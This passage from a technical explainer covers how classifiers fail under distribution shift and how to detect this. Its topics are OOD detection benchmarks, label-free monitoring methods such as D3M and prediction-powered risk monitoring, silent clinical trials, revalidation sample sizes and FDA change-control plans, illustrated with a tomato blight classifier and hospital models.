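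EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these pictures, and no combination of model and detector that a developer could use got below 51%. On NINCO, a benchmark of outside pictures whose makers carefully removed familiar objects, EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9%. Both EVA02-L figures use whichever of 21 detectors did best on each benchmark, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand could expect somewhat worse results.

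These pictures are harder to flag than most unfamiliar inputs, because people had already mistaken each of them for something with an ImageNet label. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate for a photograph of a shoe sent to a crop model. It may be a better estimate for a disease that closely resembles one on the model's list.

The study also suggests that broad pretraining helps but doesn't solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 80.2%, while DINOv3-7B, a much larger model pretrained on far more images, had 64.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can compare a picture with any written label. They gave each model a list of names for things outside ImageNet's labels, and flagged a picture if it matched those names too well compared with the 1,000 familiar ones. With about 19,600 names from a language model, the best FPR95 was 51.3%.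 With the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, it was 6.0%.

No developer would have the correct names in advance. But the 6.0% result shows that the features of a broadly pretrained model can distinguish most of these objects, which counters part of Li and colleagues' argument. The test also supports another part of it, because the model needed a list of the kinds of unfamiliar object to look for. A crop app's developers may be in a better position than this test suggests, since they could list the other crops farmers grow in a region.

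### Detectors that learn to recognise a benchmark

Some developers use examples of unfamiliar inputs to tune the detector. They normally fit it on part of an OOD dataset and test it on the rest. Passing this test shows that the detector hasn't just memorised individual pictures, but a detector that had only learned to recognise that dataset would also pass.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted detectors in the usual way, then again using only the benchmark's other OOD datasets, with the whole test dataset held out. The table gives AUROC averaged over each benchmark's datasets.

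| Fit | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset held out | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| One constant, tuned on a separate validation dataset | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary measures | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Linear fit on all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

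On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features had an AUROC of 0.945 under the usual test and 0.747 when the dataset was held out. A score with no fitting reached 0.808, so fitting had made the detector worse at recognising new kinds of input. On ImageNet, the same kind of fit improved detection on held-out datasets, but by much less than the usual test indicated.

For linear fits, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average features of familiar inputs to the average features of OOD dataset $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between that arrow and the average arrow for the other OOD datasets. Then

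$$\text{gap}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

The gap is measured in standard deviations of the detector's score. If all OOD datasets lie in the same direction from the familiar data, the cosine is 1 and the gap is 0 when the detector is applied to a new one. For an arrow of length 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives a gap of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.4 gives a gap of 1.2.

The average cosine was 0.91 for measures that don't reveal which class an input is closest to, and 0.42 for measures that do. This makes sense if each dataset tends to lie near particular classes. A detector tuned on aubergine leaves might learn that they lie near one tomato disease, which would not help it recognise a potato leaf.

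The result doesn't discredit every published score, because researchers often tune only one constant on a designated validation dataset, and the table shows that this did no harm. Lee and Kang also tested only linear fits and small neural networks, on two benchmarks. But Krumpl and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector that uses OOD examples to weight each layer of a network. Its average AUROC was 0.98 on three medical tasks but only 0.54 on ImageNet, and the best weights changed with the dataset used to tune it.

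There are also theoretical limits to what a detector can learn. Lee and Kang cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Is out-of-distribution detection learnable?*, for the point that a rule fitted to one kind of unfamiliar input is not generally guaranteed to work on another. Any useful detector must accept most familiar inputs, and if the next unfamiliar inputs all fall within the set it accepts, it will miss every one. More pictures of tomato leaves can't rule this out, because they contain no information about where aubergine leaves will fall.

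Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also limits detection. In the example with means of 0 and 2, even a detector built from both exact distributions can't get an AUROC above 0.921. Guaranteeing good detection therefore requires an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, for example that their features are far from those of familiar ones. Detection can work well where that assumption is true, as it largely was for Mahalanobis distance on the wheat task.

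### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show which answers are wrong. Suppose a farmer buys a new phone and the classifier is still right about 900 of the next 1,000 leaves. A detector that always recognises photos from the new camera would flag all 1,000, withholding the 900 correct answers along with the 100 wrong ones. A second detector that is unaffected by the change of camera might flag 80 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. The second would be much more useful to the farmer, but a benchmark that counts every photo from the new phone as unfamiliar would record that it missed 870 of 1,000.

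The two goals can also conflict when developers build the model. A classifier can still work with a new camera if its features stay much the same when the camera changes, but then those features can't be used to detect the change. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide whether they want a model to handle mild changes or to flag them.

The distinction matters in one of their own tests. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested confidence-based scores on sentences from a different collection, SNLI. FPR95 was above 95%, which they count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and three labels, so many of the answers that passed may have been correct. Finding out whether passing them did any harm would require comparing them with the correct labels.

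Harmful changes can also leave each input looking familiar. Leaves scorched by the pesticide described in the first section look exactly like blighted ones, so any score computed from a photograph will be the same for both.

The classifier that relies on brightness and symptoms has a less obvious version of this problem. About 6% of laboratory pictures have bright paper and apparent symptoms, and another 6% have dark paper and no apparent symptoms, so its two cues disagree on about 12%. A detector that uses only these cues and passes 95% of laboratory pictures has to pass both combinations, because flagging either would reject about 6%. On the farm, the cues disagree on half of the leaves, and the classifier gets most of those wrong. No single leaf is unusual enough to flag, but the rise from 12% to 50% would be easy to see in a batch of a few hundred.

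## Monitoring a deployed model without the correct answers

The tomato classifier's two cues disagree on about 12% of laboratory pictures and half of the farm's. A batch of 20 farm pictures therefore contains ten disagreements on average, but fewer than one in 20,000 laboratory batches of that size would contain ten or more. Someone who counted disagreements could notice the change from laboratory to farm pictures after about 20 leaves, without knowing which leaves had blight.

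### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test gives the probability of getting a difference this large between two batches if both came from the same distribution. When each picture yields a single number, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the statistic

$$Z=\max_z\,\lvert F_{old}(z)-F_{new}(z)\rvert$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a batch with a value of $z$ or less. A convenient number for the two-cue classifier is its confidence, which is 84% when the cues disagree and 99.8% when they agree. At $z=84\%$, $F$ is 0.12 for the laboratory and 0.50 for the farm, so $Z$ is 0.38. With 200 pictures in each batch, chance alone would push $Z$ above about 0.14 only 5% of the time.

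Photographs are harder to compare because each has thousands of pixel values. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested ways of reducing pictures to a few numbers each before comparing them. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing pictures of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change at a 5% significance level.

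The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's output probabilities for each label. Running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so with ten labels the method raises an alarm only if at least one test's p-value is below 0.5%. Earlier work had justified this approach for label shift, but it also worked well for other shifts. The table shows the share of shifts the method detected.

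| New pictures | All shifts | Large shifts | Medium shifts | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 54% | 21% | 0% |
| 100 | 47% | 82% | 38% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 96% | 66% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 100% | 76% | 54% |

A clinic that sees 20 patients a week would need almost a year to collect 1,000 cases, and would still miss most small shifts. Shifts that affect only some of the pictures are also hard to detect. With 100 pictures, the test detected 64% of shifts that altered every picture but only 25% of those that altered one in ten.

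Any method that reduces the data to a few numbers will also miss some changes. If blur from a new phone's camera makes some healthy leaves look blighted and an equal number of blighted leaves look healthy, the distribution of the classifier's outputs can stay the same while its accuracy falls.

### Detected shifts that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that were easy to detect but harmless. They trained a classifier on pictures of 100 objects taken from one side and ran it on pictures taken from the other. The shift test detected the change of angle, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in the test set. A difference that large would arise by chance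 less than once in a billion times, but it doesn't matter for classification.

With enough data, a good test will detect almost any real difference, however small. The p-value measures the evidence that the distributions differ, not how much the difference affects accuracy.

Engineers who receive too many harmless alarms may start to ignore them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives an example of an alarm that is hard to interpret. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the recorded number of page visits by younger users suddenly drops. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a change in the database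 may have corrupted the records, and someone has to repair the database. The statistical alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs other information, such as campaign dates and error logs, to identify the cause.

A few labels can also help. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new pictures from old ones, then checked the original model's answers on the pictures that the second classifier most confidently classified as new. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with far fewer labels than pictures. However, the method measures accuracy on the most unusual pictures, which may be lower than accuracy on the whole batch.

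### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A more useful monitor would estimate the model's accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple method for this, average thresholded confidence. It needs labelled data from the training domain but only unlabelled data from the new one.

Suppose a tomato classifier is wrong on 10% of held-out laboratory pictures. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those pictures fall below, say 0.72. The pictures below that level aren't necessarily the ones the classifier got wrong, because only the percentages have to match. If 25% of the farm's pictures then fall below 0.72, the estimated error on the farm is 25%.

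Because the threshold comes from the model's actual error rate, the method can work even if the model is overconfident. For a network trained on ImageNet and tested on differently collected pictures of the same objects, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate was off by 6.0 points. On a collection of satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. (Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling first in all of these tests, and used a score closely related to confidence.)

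The method did worse when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of object under familiar labels, such as dog breeds that were missing from the training data. On four such datasets, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the kinds of object were familiar. It still beat the alternatives that Garg and colleagues tried. But this harder case may well arise when a model is moved to a new tomato variety or patient group.

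The method would also fail badly on the two-cue classifier. In the laboratory, that classifier has a 2% error rate and is least confident on the 12% of pictures where its cues disagree. To match that error rate, the threshold has to put about a sixth of those pictures below it, which requires breaking ties at random. On the farm, the cues disagree on half of the leaves, so the method would estimate an error rate of a sixth of 50%, or about 8%, when the true rate is 50%.

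Garg and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer in a similar model with one reliable cue and one shortcut. But in their model the reliable cue is never wrong, so the same combination of cues has the same correct answer everywhere. In the tomato example, the symptom cue is wrong on 10% of leaves. When the cues disagree, brightness is usually right in the laboratory and usually wrong on the farm, so the same combination has a different likely answer in each place.

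### Identical photographs with different correct answers

No method can reliably estimate accuracy in every situation without labels. Suppose two farms send identical sets of 1,000 photographs, and the classifier flags the same 500 in each set as blighted. On farm A, which has an epidemic, 450 of the flagged leaves have blight and 450 of the unflagged leaves are healthy, so accuracy is 90%. On farm B, the corresponding 450 flagged leaves were scorched by a pesticide and don't have blight. The true labels of the other 550 leaves are the same as on farm A, so accuracy is 45%. A method that uses only the photographs and the classifier must give the same estimate for both farms, so it will be wrong by at least 22.5 percentage points for at least one of them.

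Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without assumptions strong enough to fix how the correct answers depend on the new inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data.

Two common assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data. In the ordinary season described in the first section, the tomato classifier flagged 140 of 1,000 leaves, and 45 of the flagged leaves had blight. Suppose it now flags 500 of 1,000.

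Under label shift, the classifier still flags 90% of blighted leaves and 10% of healthy ones, so half of the leaves must have blight for it to flag 500, and its error rate is 10%. Under covariate shift, a flagged leaf is as likely to have blight as it was before, so only 32% of the 500 flagged leaves have blight, and the error rate is about 34%. The photographs alone aren't enough to choose between these estimates, but someone who knows that a neighbour's crop has blight, or that the farmer has just bought a new phone, has some reason to prefer one.

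### Disagreement among models that fit the training data

A two-sample test can flag a harmless change of angle. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to avoid this by measuring how much models that fit the training data disagree on new data. If all these models agree, the training data probably determine the answers, but if the models disagree, the deployed model may be wrong because the training data leave the answers open.

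Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. The developer trains a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over each label's score instead of one fixed score. Averaging over the distribution gives the deployed model's answers, and sampling from it gives alternative answers.
2. The developer takes many random batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, the method draws many sets of alternative answers, measures how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers, and records the highest disagreement rate.
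3. In use, the method computes the same maximum for each new batch, and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

For example, if the highest disagreement rate is below 8% in nine out of ten familiar batches, a new batch with 15% sets off the alarm. The monitor only has to store the model and the recorded rates, not the training data, which may contain private medical records.

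The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version that has two labels and searches all the models that fit the training data. It assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct answers hasn't changed and is one of the models considered. Under those assumptions, if the deployed model's error rate rises on new data, it disagrees more often there with at least one of the models searched, namely the correct rule.

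The proof doesn't establish the reverse, that more disagreement means more error. Its argument requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the models' error on the training distribution and $\kappa$ bounds how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new distributions. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its rate can rise by at most $\kappa$, and the condition can't be met if there is any shift. An alarm is better evidence that the training data don't determine the answers on the new inputs than that the model's answers are wrong.

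D3M can also miss real harm. If models that fit the training data already disagree a lot on familiar inputs, their disagreement on new inputs may not stand out. Nguyen and colleagues show that a more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because it limits how much the other models can disagree.

They tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease data from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Camelyon17 tissue images described earlier. The table shows the share of trials in which D3M and two other methods each raised an alarm at a 10% significance level. One of these, Detectron, is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring. The other is a test on the classifier's output probabilities.

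| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Output test, 10 inputs | Output test, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% | 13% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% | 7% | 12% |
| Tissue images | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 16% | 87% |

D3M clearly beat the output test and performed about as well as Detectron, though usually somewhat worse with 50 inputs. Its results also varied a lot between runs. On the heart data with 50 inputs, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that set up the monitor once might get one that performs much worse than the average suggests.

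Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test a model that predicts whether an inpatient will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups to the test data, performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms.

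This was a replay of past records, so it doesn't show whether staff would have acted on the alarms. D3M's theory also concerns wrong labels, not badly calibrated probabilities, so D3M isn't designed to detect the problem Kopanitsa found in routine hospital use, where the intensive-care model's risk estimates became too extreme.

### Correcting an estimate with a few labels

A small random sample of correct answers removes the need for most of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such a sample with a larger set of unlabelled cases. A helper model, which can be quite inaccurate, supplies provisional labels for both sets. In the simplest version,

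$$\text{estimated error}=\hat e_{unlabelled}+(e_{labelled}-\hat e_{labelled})$$

where $\hat e$ is the classifier's error rate as judged by the helper's labels and $e$ is its error rate as judged by the correct ones. The term in brackets corrects for the helper's mistakes.

Suppose a farm app receives 1,100 photographs, and a plant pathologist examines a random 100 of the leaves. On the other 1,000, the classifier disagrees with the helper 12% of the time. On the pathologist's 100, the classifier disagrees with the helper on 14 but is wrong on 20. Comparing the classifier with the helper thus understates the error rate by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 6%, or 18%.

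The pathologist's sample alone would give an estimate of 20%, which is also fair but less precise, with a standard error of 4.0 points. If the helper and the pathologist disagree about whether the classifier was right on eight of the 100 leaves, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Without the helper, the pathologist would need to examine about 184 leaves to get the same precision.

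A poor helper adds noise to the result but doesn't bias it. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both helper terms by a weight, which they adjust using earlier data so that a less informative helper has less effect.

The labelled cases have to be a random sample of the current cases. If the pathologist examines only leaves that farmers complained about, the correction will be wrong. The same is true if a hospital learns the outcomes only for patients the model flagged.

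### False alarms under repeated checking

A monitor may run every week for years, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

Sequential tests control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One simple version allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at the first check, 1.25% at the second, 0.625% at the third, and so on. These chances add up to no more than 5% however long monitoring continues. The disadvantage is that later checks need increasingly strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues use a more efficient method, but it follows the same principle. They compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the model's average error since deployment, chosen so that the bound is likely to hold at every check simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

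$$L_t > U_0+\epsilon_{tol}$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the error in normal conditions and $\epsilon_{tol}$ is the increase that the user will tolerate. In the farm example, suppose the normal error is at most 12% and the farmer will tolerate another 5 points. The estimated error of 18% is above the 17% limit, but its lower bound is no higher than about 12%, so there would be no alarm yet.

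The researchers tested their monitor on a network classifying photographs that gradually became noisier. Each step provided one labelled photograph and 15 unlabelled ones. The network's error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled photographs did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels from the new data didn't raise an alarm during the test.

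They then monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The model's error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. A better helper led to an earlier alarm, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1.

In these experiments, the alarm depended on the labels, and the unlabelled data made it go off a little earlier. The default setting also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A hospital might find that too high, but a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

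Averaging the error since deployment adds another delay. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 days, then suddenly reaches 50%. Even with every correct answer available immediately, the average wouldn't pass 15% until 143 days later. The method suits lasting deterioration better than sudden failure, which would need a monitor that gives more weight to recent cases.

### Population changes and broken pipelines

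A data pipeline is the software that collects, combines and converts records before they reach a model. Faults in it can look like changes in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, gives the example of a music-streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If the pipeline fails to match subscribers to their listening records, it may fill in zeros. Recorded activity then also falls, but the subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before.

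The table shows how far, in points, three methods' estimates were from the model's true F1 score when the researchers simulated these changes. Reweighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, as in the remedy for covariate shift in the first section. The matching method pairs new records with old ones and assumes that the outcomes haven't changed.

| Simulated change | Assume no change | Reweighting | Matching |
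|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Half of the records lose their activity data | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Reweighting failed on the pipeline fault because it treated active subscribers with missing data as inactive people, who cancel more often. Matching failed when behaviour changed because it did not account for the higher risk of cancelling. When the fault and the behaviour change occurred together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

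Leest and colleagues propose reproducing a pipeline fault in old data with known outcomes. For example, if logs show that age is now missing from 60% of records, an engineer deletes age from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The engineer also reweights the old records using only information the fault didn't affect. The model's score on these altered records estimates its current performance. Repairing one fault at a time in the altered records also shows which repair would help most.

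On 12 public datasets with simulated missing data, this combined method's estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For a model that predicts loan defaults, though, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, the most noticeable fault wasn't always the one most worth repairing. In week 6, the software failed to find many subscribers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little, while correcting an error in the payment categories would have helped most. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who cancelled nearly doubled for reasons unrelated to the simulated faults.

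The experiments used real data, but the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. Performance estimates got worse when some faults went unidentified. A real pipeline may also have faults that nobody thought to log.

### A model that was wrong from its first day

Drift monitoring compares current data with a baseline, so it depends on the model having worked well when the baseline was taken. Zhang and colleagues state this requirement for their method, and Leest and colleagues use old data from a test set or a period of acceptable performance as the baseline. A buyer who installs a model in a new place may have no such data and may use the first month there instead.

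If the farmer does this with the two-cue classifier, its cues disagree on half of the leaves in both the first and second months. A two-sample test finds no change, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the classifier is wrong on half of the leaves. A later alarm could mean that the photographs had become more like the laboratory's and accuracy had improved. D3M has a similar problem if the farmer records its normal disagreement rates on the farm, because high disagreement there would count as normal.

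Even with correct answers, a monitor that checks only for an increase in error can miss a model that was poor from the start. With a baseline error of 50% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an alarm is justified only when the error exceeds 55%. If the original Epic sepsis model's poor performance at Michigan had been stable from the start, a monitor with a local baseline would have detected no deterioration. A fixed limit, such as a maximum share of missed sepsis cases, would avoid this problem, but checking it requires local cases with known outcomes.

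A baseline from the training domain would reveal that the new place is different. With the laboratory's 12% as the baseline, the rise to 50% would set off an alarm in the farm's first batch. The developer could supply such a baseline without sharing the training pictures, since summary figures like D3M's recorded disagreement rates are enough. But a new hospital or farm nearly always differs detectably from the training domain, so a two-sample test would probably raise an alarm on the first day even if the model worked well there. To find out whether the model works well in the new place, someone has to compare its answers with correct ones from there before relying on it.

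## Revalidating a model for a new use

Revalidation means testing a model again for a new use. A plant pathologist could discover that the two-cue classifier is wrong on half of the farm's leaves by checking a few dozen of them. Showing that a model works well enough to use requires more cases and more care about where they come from.

### What a local test must contain

The buyer or developer starts by writing down the new use. For a tomato classifier, this might be helping farmers in one district decide whether to spray, using photographs of living plants that they take with their own phones between May and September. The buyer or developer should also write down a passing score, such as catching 85% of blighted leaves, before anyone sees the results and is tempted to accept a lower one.

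Test cases should be collected the way real ones will be. If farmers will photograph whichever leaves worry them, the test set should include every photograph they take, even the blurred ones. If a pathologist picked out clear examples, the test would be easier than real use. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks medical device manufacturers whether their main analysis includes every patient or leaves out those whose tests broke the study's rules. Leaving them out can hide failures, as in the example of the ungradable eye photographs.

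The correct answers must come from someone who hasn't seen the model's output, because people often follow wrong advice. Even then, the expert and the model can make the same mistakes if they use the same evidence. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 15 of 100 leaves, and ten of those have pesticide scorch that it calls blight. If a pathologist who sees only the photographs also calls those ten leaves blight, the measured accuracy would be 95% instead of 85%. If the pathologist's ten mistakes were all on leaves that the classifier got right, the measured accuracy would be 75%. The FDA therefore asks whether errors in the reference standard (the answers treated as correct) tend to coincide with the device's errors. On the farm, a laboratory test of the leaves would avoid the problem.

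Finally, evaluators should report test results separately for groups chosen in advance, such as tomato varieties and phone models, or patient age groups and scanners. This often makes a test expensive.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the classifier is right on 85 of 100 local leaves. Another 100 leaves from the same farms would give a slightly different score, so the result needs a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of such tests. For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, a common formula is the Wilson interval:

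$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 85 out of 100, this gives an interval of 77–91%. The interval for sensitivity is wider because only diseased leaves count towards it. If 20 of the 100 leaves are diseased and the classifier catches 15 of them, its sensitivity is 75%, with an interval of 53–89%, so it might miss anywhere from one in nine diseased leaves to nearly half of them.

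A tester can estimate the required number in advance. For an interval of about five points either side of a sensitivity of 90%, the number of diseased cases is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.05^2}\approx 138$$

If the tester takes cases as they come, the total depends on how common the disease is.

| Share of cases with the disease | Cases needed to find about 138 diseased ones |
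|---|---|
| 20% | 690 |
| 5% | 2,760 |
| 1% | 13,800 |
| 0.1% | 138,000 |

These totals are for one group. A hospital that wants the same precision for four age groups needs 138 diseased patients in each.

For a rare disease, testers can collect confirmed cases and patients without the disease separately. They measure sensitivity on the first group and specificity on the second, then combine both with the local prevalence to calculate predictive values. But confirmed cases often come from specialist clinics, where the disease may be more advanced and easier to recognise, so this method can overestimate the model's sensitivity.

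### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients without showing the output to the staff who treat them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The model can't influence care, which protects patients and makes the results easier to interpret. Once staff act on alerts, a correct alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, making the alert look like a false alarm.

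*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions for new patients without showing them to the clinicians. On these patients' 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, because the model flagged every kidney. A doctor looking at one infant's result would have seen a plausible warning and no sign of this failure.

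The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, so the team gave the model each child's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one. This raised AUROC only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they saved the processed new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, AUROC rose to 0.85.

That figure may be slightly too high, because the team tried several fixes on the same patients. A second silent trial, with 711 kidneys, gave 0.91. By then the team had also retrained the model on data from the first trial, so the second result doesn't isolate the effect of the file format.

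Kwong and colleagues also report sensitivity above 90% in every group they could assess, which they take as support for the model's safety, but some of the groups are too small to support that conclusion. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, with a reported interval of 100% to 100%, but only six of the obstructed kidneys were in girls. The Wilson interval for six out of six is 61–100%. Sensitivity was also 100% among children with swelling on both sides, but that group had only one obstructed kidney. The trial's 75 obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, so they are not independent cases and the true uncertainty is larger.

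Other silent trials have found smaller drops. *DEPLOYR* describes a trial of 12 models for laboratory tests, in which the models' AUROCs were generally several points lower than on past records. One possible reason is that some data in a hospital's archive aren't available to the live system when it makes a prediction. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that a model for predicting deaths in hospital did almost as well live (AUROC 0.86) as on past records (0.87), although the share of patients who died had fallen from 3.0% to 1.6%.

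According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, how long a silent trial must run depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run that collected 375 X-ray exams in about a month, but the patient deteriorated within the prediction window after only 38 of them. If a model flagged 30 of those 38, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 64–89%, or wider if some patients had several exams.

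### Repairs after a poor result

The kidney model's input needed to be repaired. It is worth checking first whether this kind of repair is needed, because it doesn't require changing the model. The choice among the other options depends on what has changed.

| Repair | Shifts it can help with | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | Covariate shift with a technical cause, such as a file format | The patients or plants themselves differ |
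| Recalibrate the probabilities | Label shift, or risk estimates that are too extreme | The model ranks cases badly |
| Change the threshold | Label shift, or covariate shift that moves all scores up or down | The model ranks cases badly |
| Retrain on local data | Covariate shift, concept shift and new categories | The input lacks the necessary information |
| Restrict the use | Any shift confined to cases that users can recognise | Nobody can tell which cases are affected |
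| Withdraw the model | Any shift that the other repairs can't fix | |

Under pure label shift, recalibration needs only the old and new shares of diseased cases, $\pi_{old}$ and $\pi_{new}$:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{new}/(1-\pi_{new})}{\pi_{old}/(1-\pi_{old})}$$

In the tomato epidemic, the share of blighted leaves rises from 5% to 50%, so the odds of blight increase 19-fold. A leaf with a 20% probability of blight had odds of 0.25. Its new odds are 4.75, a probability of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 5% on the old scale would have flagged the same leaves as a 50% threshold on the new one. Recalibration is still useful to someone who reads the probabilities and not just the flags.

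If the cause is less clear, developers can fit a correction to local cases with known outcomes. A common correction multiplies the model's predicted log-odds by one number and adds another. Fitting these two numbers takes far fewer cases than retraining. This could correct the risk estimates of the intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed, which had become too extreme.

Recalibration and a new threshold normally leave the order of the cases unchanged, so they cannot improve AUROC. Neither could have fixed the kidney model while its AUROC was 0.50, but a new threshold might have helped after the team corrected the file format. The team had aimed for 90% sensitivity, but in the first trial the repaired model reached 98% sensitivity with only 32% specificity. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer healthy kidneys.

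Retraining can teach a model to recognise blight in images from a new camera, or add a label for aubergine. It can also introduce new shortcuts, and it can't add information that the input lacks, so training on more photographs won't help the model distinguish pesticide scorch from blight. If there are no spraying records to help tell them apart, the developer could restrict the classifier to farms that don't use the pesticide.

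A repaired model needs a test on cases that were not used to choose the repair. With 300 labelled leaves, a developer might use 150 for the repair and the other 150 for the test. Trying five repairs on the same leaves and reporting the best score would overstate how well that repair works.

### Who has to test

In the United States, the FDA authorises a medical device for an intended use, based on evidence the manufacturer supplies. The manufacturer must generally apply again if a change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make a change without a new application if the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The plan describes future changes, the tests for each one and the results it must achieve.

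The 2024 guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, gives the example of skin-lesion software validated with one camera. A plan could let the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, once tests show equivalent performance. Adding a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't cover would require a new application. Plans can also allow different changes at different hospitals, or retraining for a subgroup of the original population. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a skin-lesion program into one for another disease.

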